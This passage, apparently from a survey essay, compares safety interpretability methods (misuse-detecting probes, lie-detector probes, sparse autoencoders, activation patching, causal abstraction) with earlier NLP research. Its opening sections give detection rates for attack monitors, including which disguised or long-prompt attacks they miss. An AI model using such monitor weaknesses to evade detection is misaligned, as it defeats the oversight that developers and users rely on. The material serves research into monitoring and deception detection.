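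A standard linear probe, which averages its score over all the tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, because the other tokens in a long prompt dilute the attack's score. Suppose ten tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 20-token prompt the average is 2, which triggers the alarm, but in a 10,000-token prompt it is about −0.99. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe instead takes a weighted average within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of long harmless prompts. Taking a maximum can cause false alarms, since a long prompt offers many chances for a high score, and one of the other designs flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

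The preferred probe still missed 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories. Its overall error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the prompt. The paper also claims that one variant beat all the language models, but its own results give that variant an error of 2.50%, higher than Flash's. The best arrangement, in which the probe decided clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower error than either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

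Probes are becoming an ordinary engineering tool. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running them inside live systems, where a probe can stop a model mid-answer. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tests whether small numerical differences between hardware settings affect 768 probes, and finds that the differences do no harm when the prompt is fixed.

### Which old controls a monitor needs

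Safety researchers have tended to replace some of the NLP controls rather than adopt them. Farquhar and colleagues used a probe with random weights as a baseline, which shows whether training the probe helped. Zhang and Bowman used a random network, which shows whether training the language model helped. Testing a probe on new subjects partly replaces control tasks, because memorised words help it little there. But these tests can't rule out a confound present in both the old and new data, such as true statements also being commonly believed.

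Newer work also draws on control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, which Elazar co-wrote, covers them and amnesic probing in its discussion of probing standards. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), which came out of the training programme AI Safety Camp, cites Hewitt and Liang. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts their method to models' written reasoning. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from the reasoning will help the model to answer directly. Activations from earlier positions help more often, so a probe could score well by learning position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in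 another, so they had learned more than position.

A misuse monitor doesn't need to pass an amnesic test, because a probe that reliably flags attacks is useful even if the model ignores the information the probe reads. Selectivity isn't essential either, provided the probe works on new prompts like those it will be used on. The more relevant baseline is a classifier that sees only the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes this comparison for AI agents, testing whether activations improve predictions beyond what a capable observer could infer from the same visible history. If they don't, the probe isn't revealing anything hidden, though it may still be worth having because it takes little compute.

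Lie detectors need stricter tests, because they are meant to find a difference between what a model represents and what it writes. Calling an output a lie is a claim about the model's beliefs, so Levinstein and Herrmann's condition of use applies. A probe that relies on a correlate of deception can also stop working when further training breaks the correlation, and Cooney's trained liars show how large the drop in performance can be. For these probes, removing the direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes would be worth the extra work.

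## Sparse features: from word vectors to sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that somebody thought to look for, whereas dictionary learning needs no labels. It produces a list of directions, which researchers then try to interpret. NLP researchers used it on word vectors from 2015, and a group of neuroscientists and machine learning researchers applied it to a transformer in 2021. Safety researchers took it up in 2023 in the form of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), now one of the most popular tools in mechanistic interpretability.

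### How dictionary learning works

The method describes a vector *x* as a sum of a few directions:

*x* ≈ c₁ × d₁ + c₂ × d₂ + ... + cₘ × dₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ make up the dictionary, which stays the same for every vector. The coefficients change from one vector to the next, and most of them should be zero. Training looks for the dictionary and coefficients that minimise the average of

loss = (squared distance between *x* and the sum) + λ × (|c₁| + |c₂| + ... + |cₘ|)

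The number λ determines how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and *x* is (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions together reproduce *x* exactly with coefficients of 1.2 and 1.6, and the third does so alone with a coefficient of 2.0. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 for the pair and 0.20 for the single direction, so the single direction is better. Lowering its coefficient to 1.95 reduces the total slightly, to 0.1975, because the error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.195. The penalty therefore shrinks the coefficients that remain as well as removing the others.

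Classical sparse coding works out the best coefficients separately for each vector. An autoencoder instead trains a small network, the encoder, to compute them in one step:

c = ReLU(*Mx* + *b*)

Here *M* is a matrix, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If the rows of *M* are the three directions above, *Mx* is (1.2, 1.6, 2.0), so without *b* all three coefficients would be active. Constants of −1.6 for the first two would make those coefficients zero. But the encoder uses the same constants for every vector, so it may miss the best description of a particular one, although it can process millions of vectors quickly.

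### Word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to existing word vectors. For example, they turned GloVe vectors of 300 numbers into vectors of 3,000 numbers, 91% of them zero. The new vectors scored an average of 4.2 points higher than the originals on a set of language tasks.

A word intrusion test measured whether single dimensions made sense to people. A judge sees five words, four that score highest on one dimension and one that scores low on it, and tries to pick the low-scoring "intruder". In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Three judges averaged 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones.

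Faruqui's paper helped inspire work on word senses by Arora and colleagues, who also had people judge the results. The directions their method assigned to "spring" were close to words such as "brakes" and "suspension", "flower" and "fragrant", and "creek" and "brook". To test the method, they mixed a word's true senses with senses of other words to make a list of 20, each represented by eight related words. When their program picked four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers did about as well. Arora and colleagues also reran the method from different random starting points. A large fraction of the directions came back, and they used this to choose the size of their dictionary.

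In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) used an autoencoder instead. They trained it on the vectors of 15,000 common words and gave each word 1,000 coefficients between 0 and 1. Their loss limits each coefficient's average across words and adds a penalty of *c* × (1 − *c*) for each coefficient *c*, which pushes coefficients towards 0 or 1. Four coefficients of 0.5 have the same average as two zeros and two ones, but this penalty totals 1 for the first set and 0 for the second. The researchers also tried the simpler penalty in the formula above, but the resulting dimensions scored lower on an automatic measure of coherence at a similar level of reconstruction error.

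In Subramanian and colleagues' intrusion test, crowd workers found the intruder in 68% of questions about SPINE's version of GloVe, compared with 28% for Faruqui and colleagues' method and 23% for the original vectors. Faruqui and colleagues' method had earlier scored 71%. One likely reason for the difference is that the earlier test used the 25 dimensions with the highest variance from each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues chose 300 at random. The dictionaries also differed in size. An interpretability score depends heavily on which dimensions the judges see.

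### From BERT to Claude

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) moved from word vectors to activations. They learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers of BERT, which took about two days on one consumer graphics card. They complained that probes can only confirm structure researchers already expect, and hoped a dictionary would reveal structure they did not expect. The team included Bruno Olshausen, who had used sparse coding in the 1990s to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images, and the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun. The team therefore fits the label "academic NLP" only loosely, although the paper appeared at an ACL-affiliated workshop.

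Yun and colleagues interpreted each direction by reading the texts where its coefficient was highest. One direction responded to "left" as a verb. In the lowest layer it didn't distinguish the word's senses, but by layer 4 it separated the verb from other uses almost perfectly. Another responded to measurements with a conversion in brackets, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its top 200 examples in layer 6 contained such a conversion, but 64.5% did in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Yun and colleagues also wrote test sentences for a direction that seemed to detect strings of adjectives. Swapping in other adjectives barely changed its coefficient (9.2 instead of 9.5), and the coefficient was zero for an unrelated sentence with a quotation mark.

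A direction in the upper layers responded to repeated text, whatever the words were. Yun and colleagues left the role of attention in this to future research. Nine months later, Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, a mechanism for closely related behaviour.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) is by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who came from the safety side and had ties to MATS and Apollo Research. They wanted to undo superposition, and trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models, using 5 to 50 million activation vectors. Language models replaced the human judges. GPT-4 read texts that activated a feature and wrote a description, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the feature's activations on other texts. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

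SAE features scored much higher than single neurons and random directions in the early layers. But by layer 4 they scored about the same as independent component analysis, an older statistical method, and in the last layer they offered little improvement. Scores also varied a lot between features, with the first five in one dictionary ranging from −0.11 to 0.57.

Cunningham and colleagues then tested whether features affect the model's output. Removing one that responds to apostrophes mainly made "s" less likely as the next token. Changing the model's answers in Wang and colleagues' name task also took fewer edits to SAE features than to principal components. But the SAE lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between) from 25 to 40.

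A few weeks later, in Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Cunningham co-authored, extracted 34 million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Some features responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, even though the SAE's training data contained only text. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai later released Llama Scope, a set of SAEs for Meta's Llama.

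An SAE describes what a layer contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder has a similar structure, but it receives the input of a feed-forward part and learns to predict that part's output:

feed-forward output ≈ sum of cⱼ × dⱼ, with each cⱼ computed from the feed-forward input

Researchers can then replace the original feed-forward part with a sparse one. If they also hold the attention weights fixed, they can calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to a later one. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders to find circuits. In 2025, Anthropic traced circuits using a version in which a feature can contribute to several later layers, and drew graphs of the features leading to a particular answer. These graphs describe the replacement model, so they can mislead wherever it computes something different from the original.

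### What safety researchers repeated

The core method predates 2023. Cunningham and colleagues minimised squared error plus the absolute size of the coefficients, as Faruqui and colleagues had done apart from a small extra term. Subramanian and colleagues had already used an autoencoder, and Yun and colleagues had decomposed a transformer. Faruqui and colleagues had also used more features relative to dimensions, with at least ten per dimension of the original vectors, compared with two in Cunningham and colleagues' main comparison.

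The absolute scale did increase, however. Subramanian and colleagues had one vector for each of 15,000 words, but a transformer produces a new vector for every token it reads, so the data are almost unlimited. Larger dictionaries need that much data because a feature that occurs once in a million tokens hardly appears in a small sample. The causal tests were also a clear advance. Word vectors alone don't produce an output that researchers could try to change, and Yun and colleagues tested only what activated their directions, not how those directions affected the model's output.

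Automated scoring let researchers check far more features than people could read, but they gave up the word intrusion test, in which people do the judging and the chance level is easy to calculate. A language model's score is harder to interpret without a control. Cunningham and colleagues used random directions as a control, but this tests whether the SAE learned something useful about the activations, not whether the language model had learned anything.

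SAE papers have credited earlier work inconsistently. Cunningham and colleagues cited the research on the visual cortex and described Yun and colleagues' approach as similar to their own. They cited none of the three word-vector papers, although Yun and colleagues cite two of them on their first page. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which applies SAEs to image models, lists both SPINE and Yun and colleagues as predecessors. It also traces "k-sparse" autoencoders, which keep only the *k* largest coefficients, to work by Makhzani and Frey in 2013. SAE researchers now use this design under the name TopK.

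The complaint about reinvention is therefore fair about the method but not the experiments, since nobody could have found features in Claude in 2015. A fuller reference list would probably not have changed what Cunningham and colleagues built, but it might have encouraged them to rerun their dictionaries and compare the results, as Arora and colleagues had.

### Features in random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) added a missing control by training SAEs both on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens highlighted in other texts were tokens that activated the feature.

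For the largest model, the scores for trained and random copies overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a further control, where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the random copies scored well because a random network normally starts from the same vector whenever it reads "cat", so an SAE can find a "cat" feature that is very easy to describe. In NLP, Zhang and Bowman had already found the same effect in 2018 with probes on language models. Heap and colleagues don't cite them, and credit the idea of a random baseline to a computer vision study of saliency maps.

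Heap and colleagues also found that trained and random models differ in how widely a feature's activation spreads across different tokens. They measured this spread with entropy, which is 0 bits if the feature responds to one token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, but stayed low in random models. This is a rough measure, since a meaningless feature can also respond to many tokens, and the control with changing vectors had high entropy throughout.

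Defenders of SAEs can also use much of this evidence. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues compared trained and random one-layer transformers, and their scores distinguished the two. Heap and colleagues report a similar gap in their smallest models, but a narrower one in larger models. They also cite a study of chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. A random network processes its input in a simple way, so an SAE that finds single-word features in it may be describing it correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this, and say that their results don't show that SAEs fail on trained models.

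That reply defends the method but not the average scores. If a random network can get the same score, the score isn't evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned, so researchers need other evidence for each feature, such as a test of its effect on the model's output.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Google's Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One fixed the dictionary directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's directions at random values. The third, "soft-frozen", let each dictionary direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8.

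Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on standard measures. This mostly holds for the soft-frozen version. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for a fully trained SAE and about 60% for the fully fixed versions. Its features were almost as easy to describe (0.88 against 0.90). On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there, a fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74 at the higher activity levels. The soft-frozen version did as well or better, but the version with fixed random dictionary directions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

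Soft-frozen directions are much less random than they sound. A cosine of 0.8 allows a learned component of length 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a learned component of 0.6 is large. Training also left the encoder unconstrained. The results for the fully fixed versions are better evidence about randomness, and they suggest that training the directions helps with reconstruction and editing.

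When the task was to find single features that predict a concept, the SAE with fixed random dictionary directions equalled the fully trained one in one setting, with both scoring 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Hewitt and Liang had used control tasks to expose a related problem with probes.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. The TopK design recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while failing to find the features, but how badly it fails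 depends on its design.

These results matter most if the goal is to list all of a model's features, because a rare feature could be the important one. Cunningham and colleagues mention this goal as a way to guarantee that a model won't deceive anyone. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran the same check on SAEs that Arora and colleagues had run on word vectors. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, and only 30% of the features were shared. TopK, the best design in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, was less stable than the older design with an absolute-value penalty. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way of dividing up the activations, rather than a full list of what the model uses. Researchers can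 still use a feature from such a dictionary if it passes a causal test, but a feature's absence from the dictionary is no evidence that the model lacks it.

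## Causal interventions inside the model

Probes and sparse autoencoders need causal tests. In most of these tests, researchers run a model on a text, replace one of its activations with the activation from another text, and see how the answer changes. NLP researchers were doing this to transformers by 2020, but a popular guide for newcomers to safety interpretability traced it to a 2022 paper.

### Patching one activation

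Suppose researchers want to know which part of a model carries the plural of "keys" to the end of "The keys to the cabinet". They need a second text that differs in number and little else, such as "The key to the cabinet". They measure the model's preference as the score of "are" minus the score of "is", and run the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The keys to the cabinet", and the researchers save its activations.
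2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The key to the cabinet".
3. In the patched run, it reads "The key to the cabinet" again, but the researchers replace one activation, such as one attention head's output at "cabinet", with the value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

Mechanistic Validity's *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, which documents a set of such experiments, puts the result on a common scale:

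normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the preference is 3.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The effect is (1.5 + 2.0) ÷ (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.70, so patching this one head restores 70% of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. A head that moves the preference only to −1.9 has an effect of 0.02. Unlike the direct contribution calculated in the first section, this effect includes whatever later components do with the head's output.

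The second text determines what the experiment can find. Both texts need a verb next, so patching between them can't show which parts of the model detect this.

The result also depends on the direction of the swap. If either of two heads can supply the plural on its own, restoring one in the corrupted run fixes the answer, so that head looks decisive. Damaging it in the clean run changes almost nothing, because the other head still works. The backup heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit cause this kind of problem.

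### Four versions of the operation

Four well-known methods share this operation:

| Method | What researchers replace | What they conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis | A neuron's value or a head's attention weights, using those from an edited sentence | How much of the edit's effect passes through that component |
| Interchange intervention | The activations at one location, using those from another input | Whether the location plays the role of a variable in an algorithm |
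| Causal tracing | An activation in a run on damaged input, using its undamaged value | Which locations can restore a fact |
| Path patching | A head's output, but only where chosen later components receive it | Which components pass information to which |

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates direct effects from indirect ones. A drug may affect a patient's health directly, and also indirectly, by causing headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated the parts of a language model as intermediate steps between cause and effect, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio,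 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 93.

To measure a neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". In GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144. They also ran a copy of the model with random weights, a control that many later studies of sparse autoencoders lacked. On the sentences about professions, the total effect was 0.12 in the random copy and 112 in the trained model. The gap was much smaller on the two datasets they used for attention heads (0.07 against 0.25, and 0.05 against 0.10).

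In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) used the swap to test whether BERT uses a specific algorithm. "Dance" implies "move", but "not move" implies "not dance", because negation reverses the relation. A simple program could work out how the two words are related, store the answer in a variable, and reverse it if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores that variable at some location, swapping in activations from a sentence pair whose words have the opposite relation should reverse BERT's answer, and swapping in activations from a pair whose words have the same relation should leave it unchanged.

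They made about seven million swaps at the most promising of 36 locations, one for every pair of the 2,678 examples. The largest group they found in which every swap had the predicted result contained 98 examples. That is under 4% of the data, so "partially" in the title is about right, but the test is strict because one failed swap keeps two examples out of the same group. If the swaps had changed the answers at random, they would have expected fewer than 10⁻⁸ groups larger than 20.

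Causal tracing is a method for locating where a model recalls facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored one activation at a time and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, about 47% of the loss. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward modules in the middle layers recall facts about the subject. Researchers dispute whether locating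 facts this way helps with editing them.

With noise, researchers don't need to find a suitable second prompt, but the noise may put the model into states that no real text produces. Noise also doesn't control for the subject being a famous landmark, as a prompt about the Colosseum would.

All three of these methods let a replaced activation affect everything after it. With path patching, Wang and colleagues limited the effect to chosen routes. They took a head's output from a sentence with three unrelated names and sent it to the final scores without letting it affect other attention heads. Replacing the outputs of three heads in the last layers greatly reduced the preference for the correct name. Replacing those of two others greatly increased it, so those two normally reduce that preference. They then looked for earlier heads that affected where the first three attend, and found four that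 direct their attention away from the repeated name. By repeating this step, they worked backwards through the circuit.

### Who credited whom

The researchers mostly credit each other's work in their papers. Meng and colleagues cite Vig's mediation analysis on their first page, and Yonatan Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Redwood Research, describe path patching as a generalisation of mediation analysis. Vig's team and Geiger's both cite a 2018 study of grammatical number by Giulianelli and colleagues as an earlier example of intervening on a network's activations.

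In 2022, Nanda's teaching document *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* wrongly credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues, calling it "a technique introduced in the ROME paper" (ROME is their editing method). Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote and credit the two 2020 papers by Vig's and Geiger's teams with first applying the technique to neural networks.

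This was a mistake about history rather than an independent reinvention, and a reader who followed the reference to Meng and colleagues would have found Vig's paper almost immediately. The mistake was also short-lived. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) credits Vig and Geiger, and lists "interchange intervention", "resample ablation" and "causal tracing" as other names for activation patching. Having several names probably did more harm than the missing credit, since a search for one of them may find only part of the literature.

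### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching shows that an activation matters without showing what it represents. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) turned the interchange intervention into a general test of whether a network follows a given algorithm. In its example, a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y* at some location L1, holds *z* at another, L2, and then adds the two values.

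For the input (1, 2, 3), the network answers 6. The researchers replace the activations at L1 with those from the input (4, 5, 6). If L1 holds *x* + *y*, the network should now answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, and swaps at L2 also succeed, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the answer as making the matching swap in the network. Together, these results establish both what L1 represents and how the network uses it.

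Real networks pass only in part. The 2021 team trained a BERT model to judge how two sentences are logically related, and it was right 88% of the time on a hard test. They took 1,000 examples that the model got right, tried the swap on all million ordered pairs, and found groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. The groups were much smaller for an older recurrent network, which scored only 46% on the same test.

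They also trained probes at the same locations. For the relation between the two sentences' object phrases, the probes succeeded at nearly every location, but swaps succeeded at only a few. Subtracting the probes' accuracy on a control task did not qualitatively change their results. Elazar and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by deleting information from BERT, but swaps also test a prediction about what the model will answer instead.

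Later work usually reports interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output. This measure is more convenient than searching for groups of examples, but also weaker. *PLOT* (2026) notes that high accuracy supports the hypothesis on the pairs tested but does not by itself establish an exact abstraction.

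Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed a different test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. As Nanda explains it, a hypothesis about a circuit implies that some things don't matter, so researchers should be able to change them without changing the model's behaviour. In the addition network, if L1 holds only *x* + *y*, they can replace its activations with those from the inputs (2, 1, 9) or (0, 3, 7), because the first two numbers still add up to 3. They can also take L2's activations from any input in which *z* is 3, and everything outside the hypothesis from random inputs, and the network's answer should still be 6.

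The usual score has the same form as the normalised effect:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The loss measures the model's errors, and the baseline is its loss when its answers are shuffled among the inputs. If the baseline is 3.0, the original loss 1.0 and the scrubbed loss 1.2, the hypothesis recovers 90%. A high score means that the test found nothing important missing from the hypothesis, but it is informative only if the hypothesis is specific. The hypothesis that everything matters permits no replacements, so it always recovers 100%.

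*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) cites an argument by Geiger and others that mediation analysis, circuit studies and causal scrubbing are all forms of causal abstraction analysis. Even if they are, the two tests can give different results for the same hypothesis, for at least two reasons.

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing differ first in how they treat parts of the model that the hypothesis leaves out. During an interchange intervention, the rest of the network keeps running on the original input, so an omitted component still contributes to the output. Causal scrubbing feeds that component random inputs, and the score falls if it was important. An interchange intervention can therefore confirm one step of an algorithm while the rest is still unknown, whereas causal scrubbing tests whether the hypothesis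 is complete.

Second, interchange interventions check each answer against the algorithm's prediction, while scrubbing usually checks only whether average performance stays the same. For example, the addition network might have a flaw at L1 that makes the answer 1 too high whenever *x* is odd. It would then answer 7 for (1, 2, 3) and 6 for (2, 1, 3). Scrubbing may swap the activations at L1 between these two inputs, because *x* + *y* is the same, and the answers become 6 and 7. The error has moved from one input to the other, but the average loss is unchanged, so the hypothesis recovers 100% even though L1 also encodes whether *x* is odd.

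An interchange intervention could expose the flaw, since taking L1's value from (5, 4, 6) gives 13 where the algorithm predicts 12. But the 2021 experiments used only inputs that the network got right, and the same filter would remove (5, 4, 6) and hide the flaw again. A simple improvement to scrubbing would be to compare each scrubbed answer with the model's original answer instead of comparing average losses.

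### Swapping a single direction

In both tests, researchers have to choose which locations to examine and may miss a structure. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes this problem for causal abstraction. If features are directions rather than neurons, the number of candidates is unlimited. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments*, addresses this by training a set of directions until swapping the activations along them changes the network's answers as the algorithm predicts.

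For one direction *v* of length 1, a swap from text A into text B is

patched activations = activations for B + (p_A − p_B) × *v*

where p_A and p_B are the weighted sums that *v* gives for the two texts. With the "plural subject" direction (0.6, 0.8) from the first section, "The keys to the cabinet" had activations (2, 1) and a sum of 2.0, and "The key to the cabinet" had (−1, 0.5) and −0.2. The patched activations are (−1, 0.5) + 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.32, 2.26). Their sum along *v* is now 2.0, and everything at right angles to *v* is as it was.

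Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping activations along a direction can change the answer in the expected way even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and Lange did this work at MATS, and the main advocates of distributed alignment search were academics at Stanford, so the dispute that followed was largely between the AI safety and academic NLP communities.

An invented example with two neurons contains the whole problem. Both neurons have the value 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one. The next step adds the first neuron to the score of "are" and subtracts the second:

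contribution to "are" = neuron 1 − neuron 2

The two neurons always cancel, so their combined contribution is zero, and swapping both from the plural sentence into the singular one does nothing. But swapping only neuron 1 gives the values (1, −1), a combination that neither sentence produces, and raises the score of "are" by 2. A researcher who tried only this swap would conclude that neuron 1 controls the verb.

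Neuron 1 appears to work because it mixes two other directions. The activations differ between plural and singular along (1, 1), but moving along that direction has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Moving along (1, −1) does affect the output, but both sentences have a value of zero along it. They call this direction dormant. The swap converts the singular-plural difference along the disconnected direction into a change along the dormant one.

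The feed-forward layers of a transformer offer many opportunities for this because they typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on Wang and colleagues' name task. Distributed alignment search found a direction in one feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although the original analysis suggested that this layer contributes little to the circuit.

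They still used the method to find a direction that carries the same information, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses this direction. They advise looking for evidence beyond the change in the final answer, and they consider swaps in the residual stream less likely to mislead. They also showed the same illusion when models recall facts, where it could explain why researchers could edit a fact in layers that did not seem to store it.

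In a 2024 reply to Makelov and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it, including some that Makelov's team would accept. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov's team had trained and evaluated their directions. They still thought the examples had moved the field forward.

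The two neurons show why the definition is hard to settle. Neuron 1 represents grammatical number, and the next step reads it. It is therefore accurate to say that, in this small network, neuron 1 raises the score of "are" after a plural subject and neuron 2 cancels the increase. Makelov and colleagues recognise that their illusion is equivalent to two parts that cancel, but they find it implausible that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair by design. They think at least some of the pairs are a by-product of having so many dimensions.

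The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "represents", and researchers can avoid much of it by making a narrower claim, such as that the model's preference for "are" normally depends on this component. Swapping the whole component is a good check of that claim, and the two neurons fail it. Another check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and repeat the swap. For neuron 1 that leaves (1, −1). The two sentences don't differ along that direction, so the effect disappears. A direction that the model normally relies on should pass both checks, unless a backup component hides its effect.

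### Mappings that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search looks for directions, which restricts it to linear combinations of activations. The more general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) allows researchers to use any reversible translation of the activations into new variables, make the swap there and translate back. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues argued that this freedom makes the test uninformative. They proved that, under assumptions they considered reasonable, a sufficiently flexible translation can map any neural network to any algorithm.

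The addition network shows roughly how this can happen. Suppose a researcher believes that it computes *y* + *z* first, when it actually computes *x* + *y* first. A very flexible translation can work like a lookup table. It matches each pattern of activations that leads to a given answer, such as 12, with some combination of the researcher's variables that adds up to that answer. After a swap, the researcher looks up the new combination and puts the matching activations back into the network, which then gives the predicted answer. The wrong algorithm passes because the table performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

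Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice. With flexible translations, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the name task in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

NLP researchers had already had much the same argument about probes. A flexible translation has the same fault as the large probes that memorised Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Intervening on the network doesn't fix this, because the translation determines which activations are put back in. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already listed the choice between expressive and constrained mappings among the debates that interpretability researchers were repeating. Tiago Pimentel contributed to both debates, co-authoring *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* in 2020 and the 2025 paper.

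The most common defence is to allow only linear translations, which rules out lookup tables. This assumes that models store features as directions, and a linear search will miss anything stored another way. Sutter and colleagues accept that restrictions help, but object that causal abstraction provides no basis for choosing one restriction over another, so its conclusions depend on a separate assumption about how models encode information.

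Researchers can test that assumption by adapting the older remedies for probes. They can fit the same kind of translation to a network with random weights, as Zhang and Bowman did with probes, and discount any accuracy that the random network also reaches. They can fit it on some names and test it on others, where a translation that has only memorised cases should fail. They can also weigh the translation's complexity against the accuracy it gains, following Voita and Titov's work on description length, but there is no agreed way to trade one off against the other. If a translation is slightly more complex and slightly more accurate, it may have found a feature that linear methods miss, or it may be performing some of the computation attributed to the network.

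## Steering a model by adding vectors

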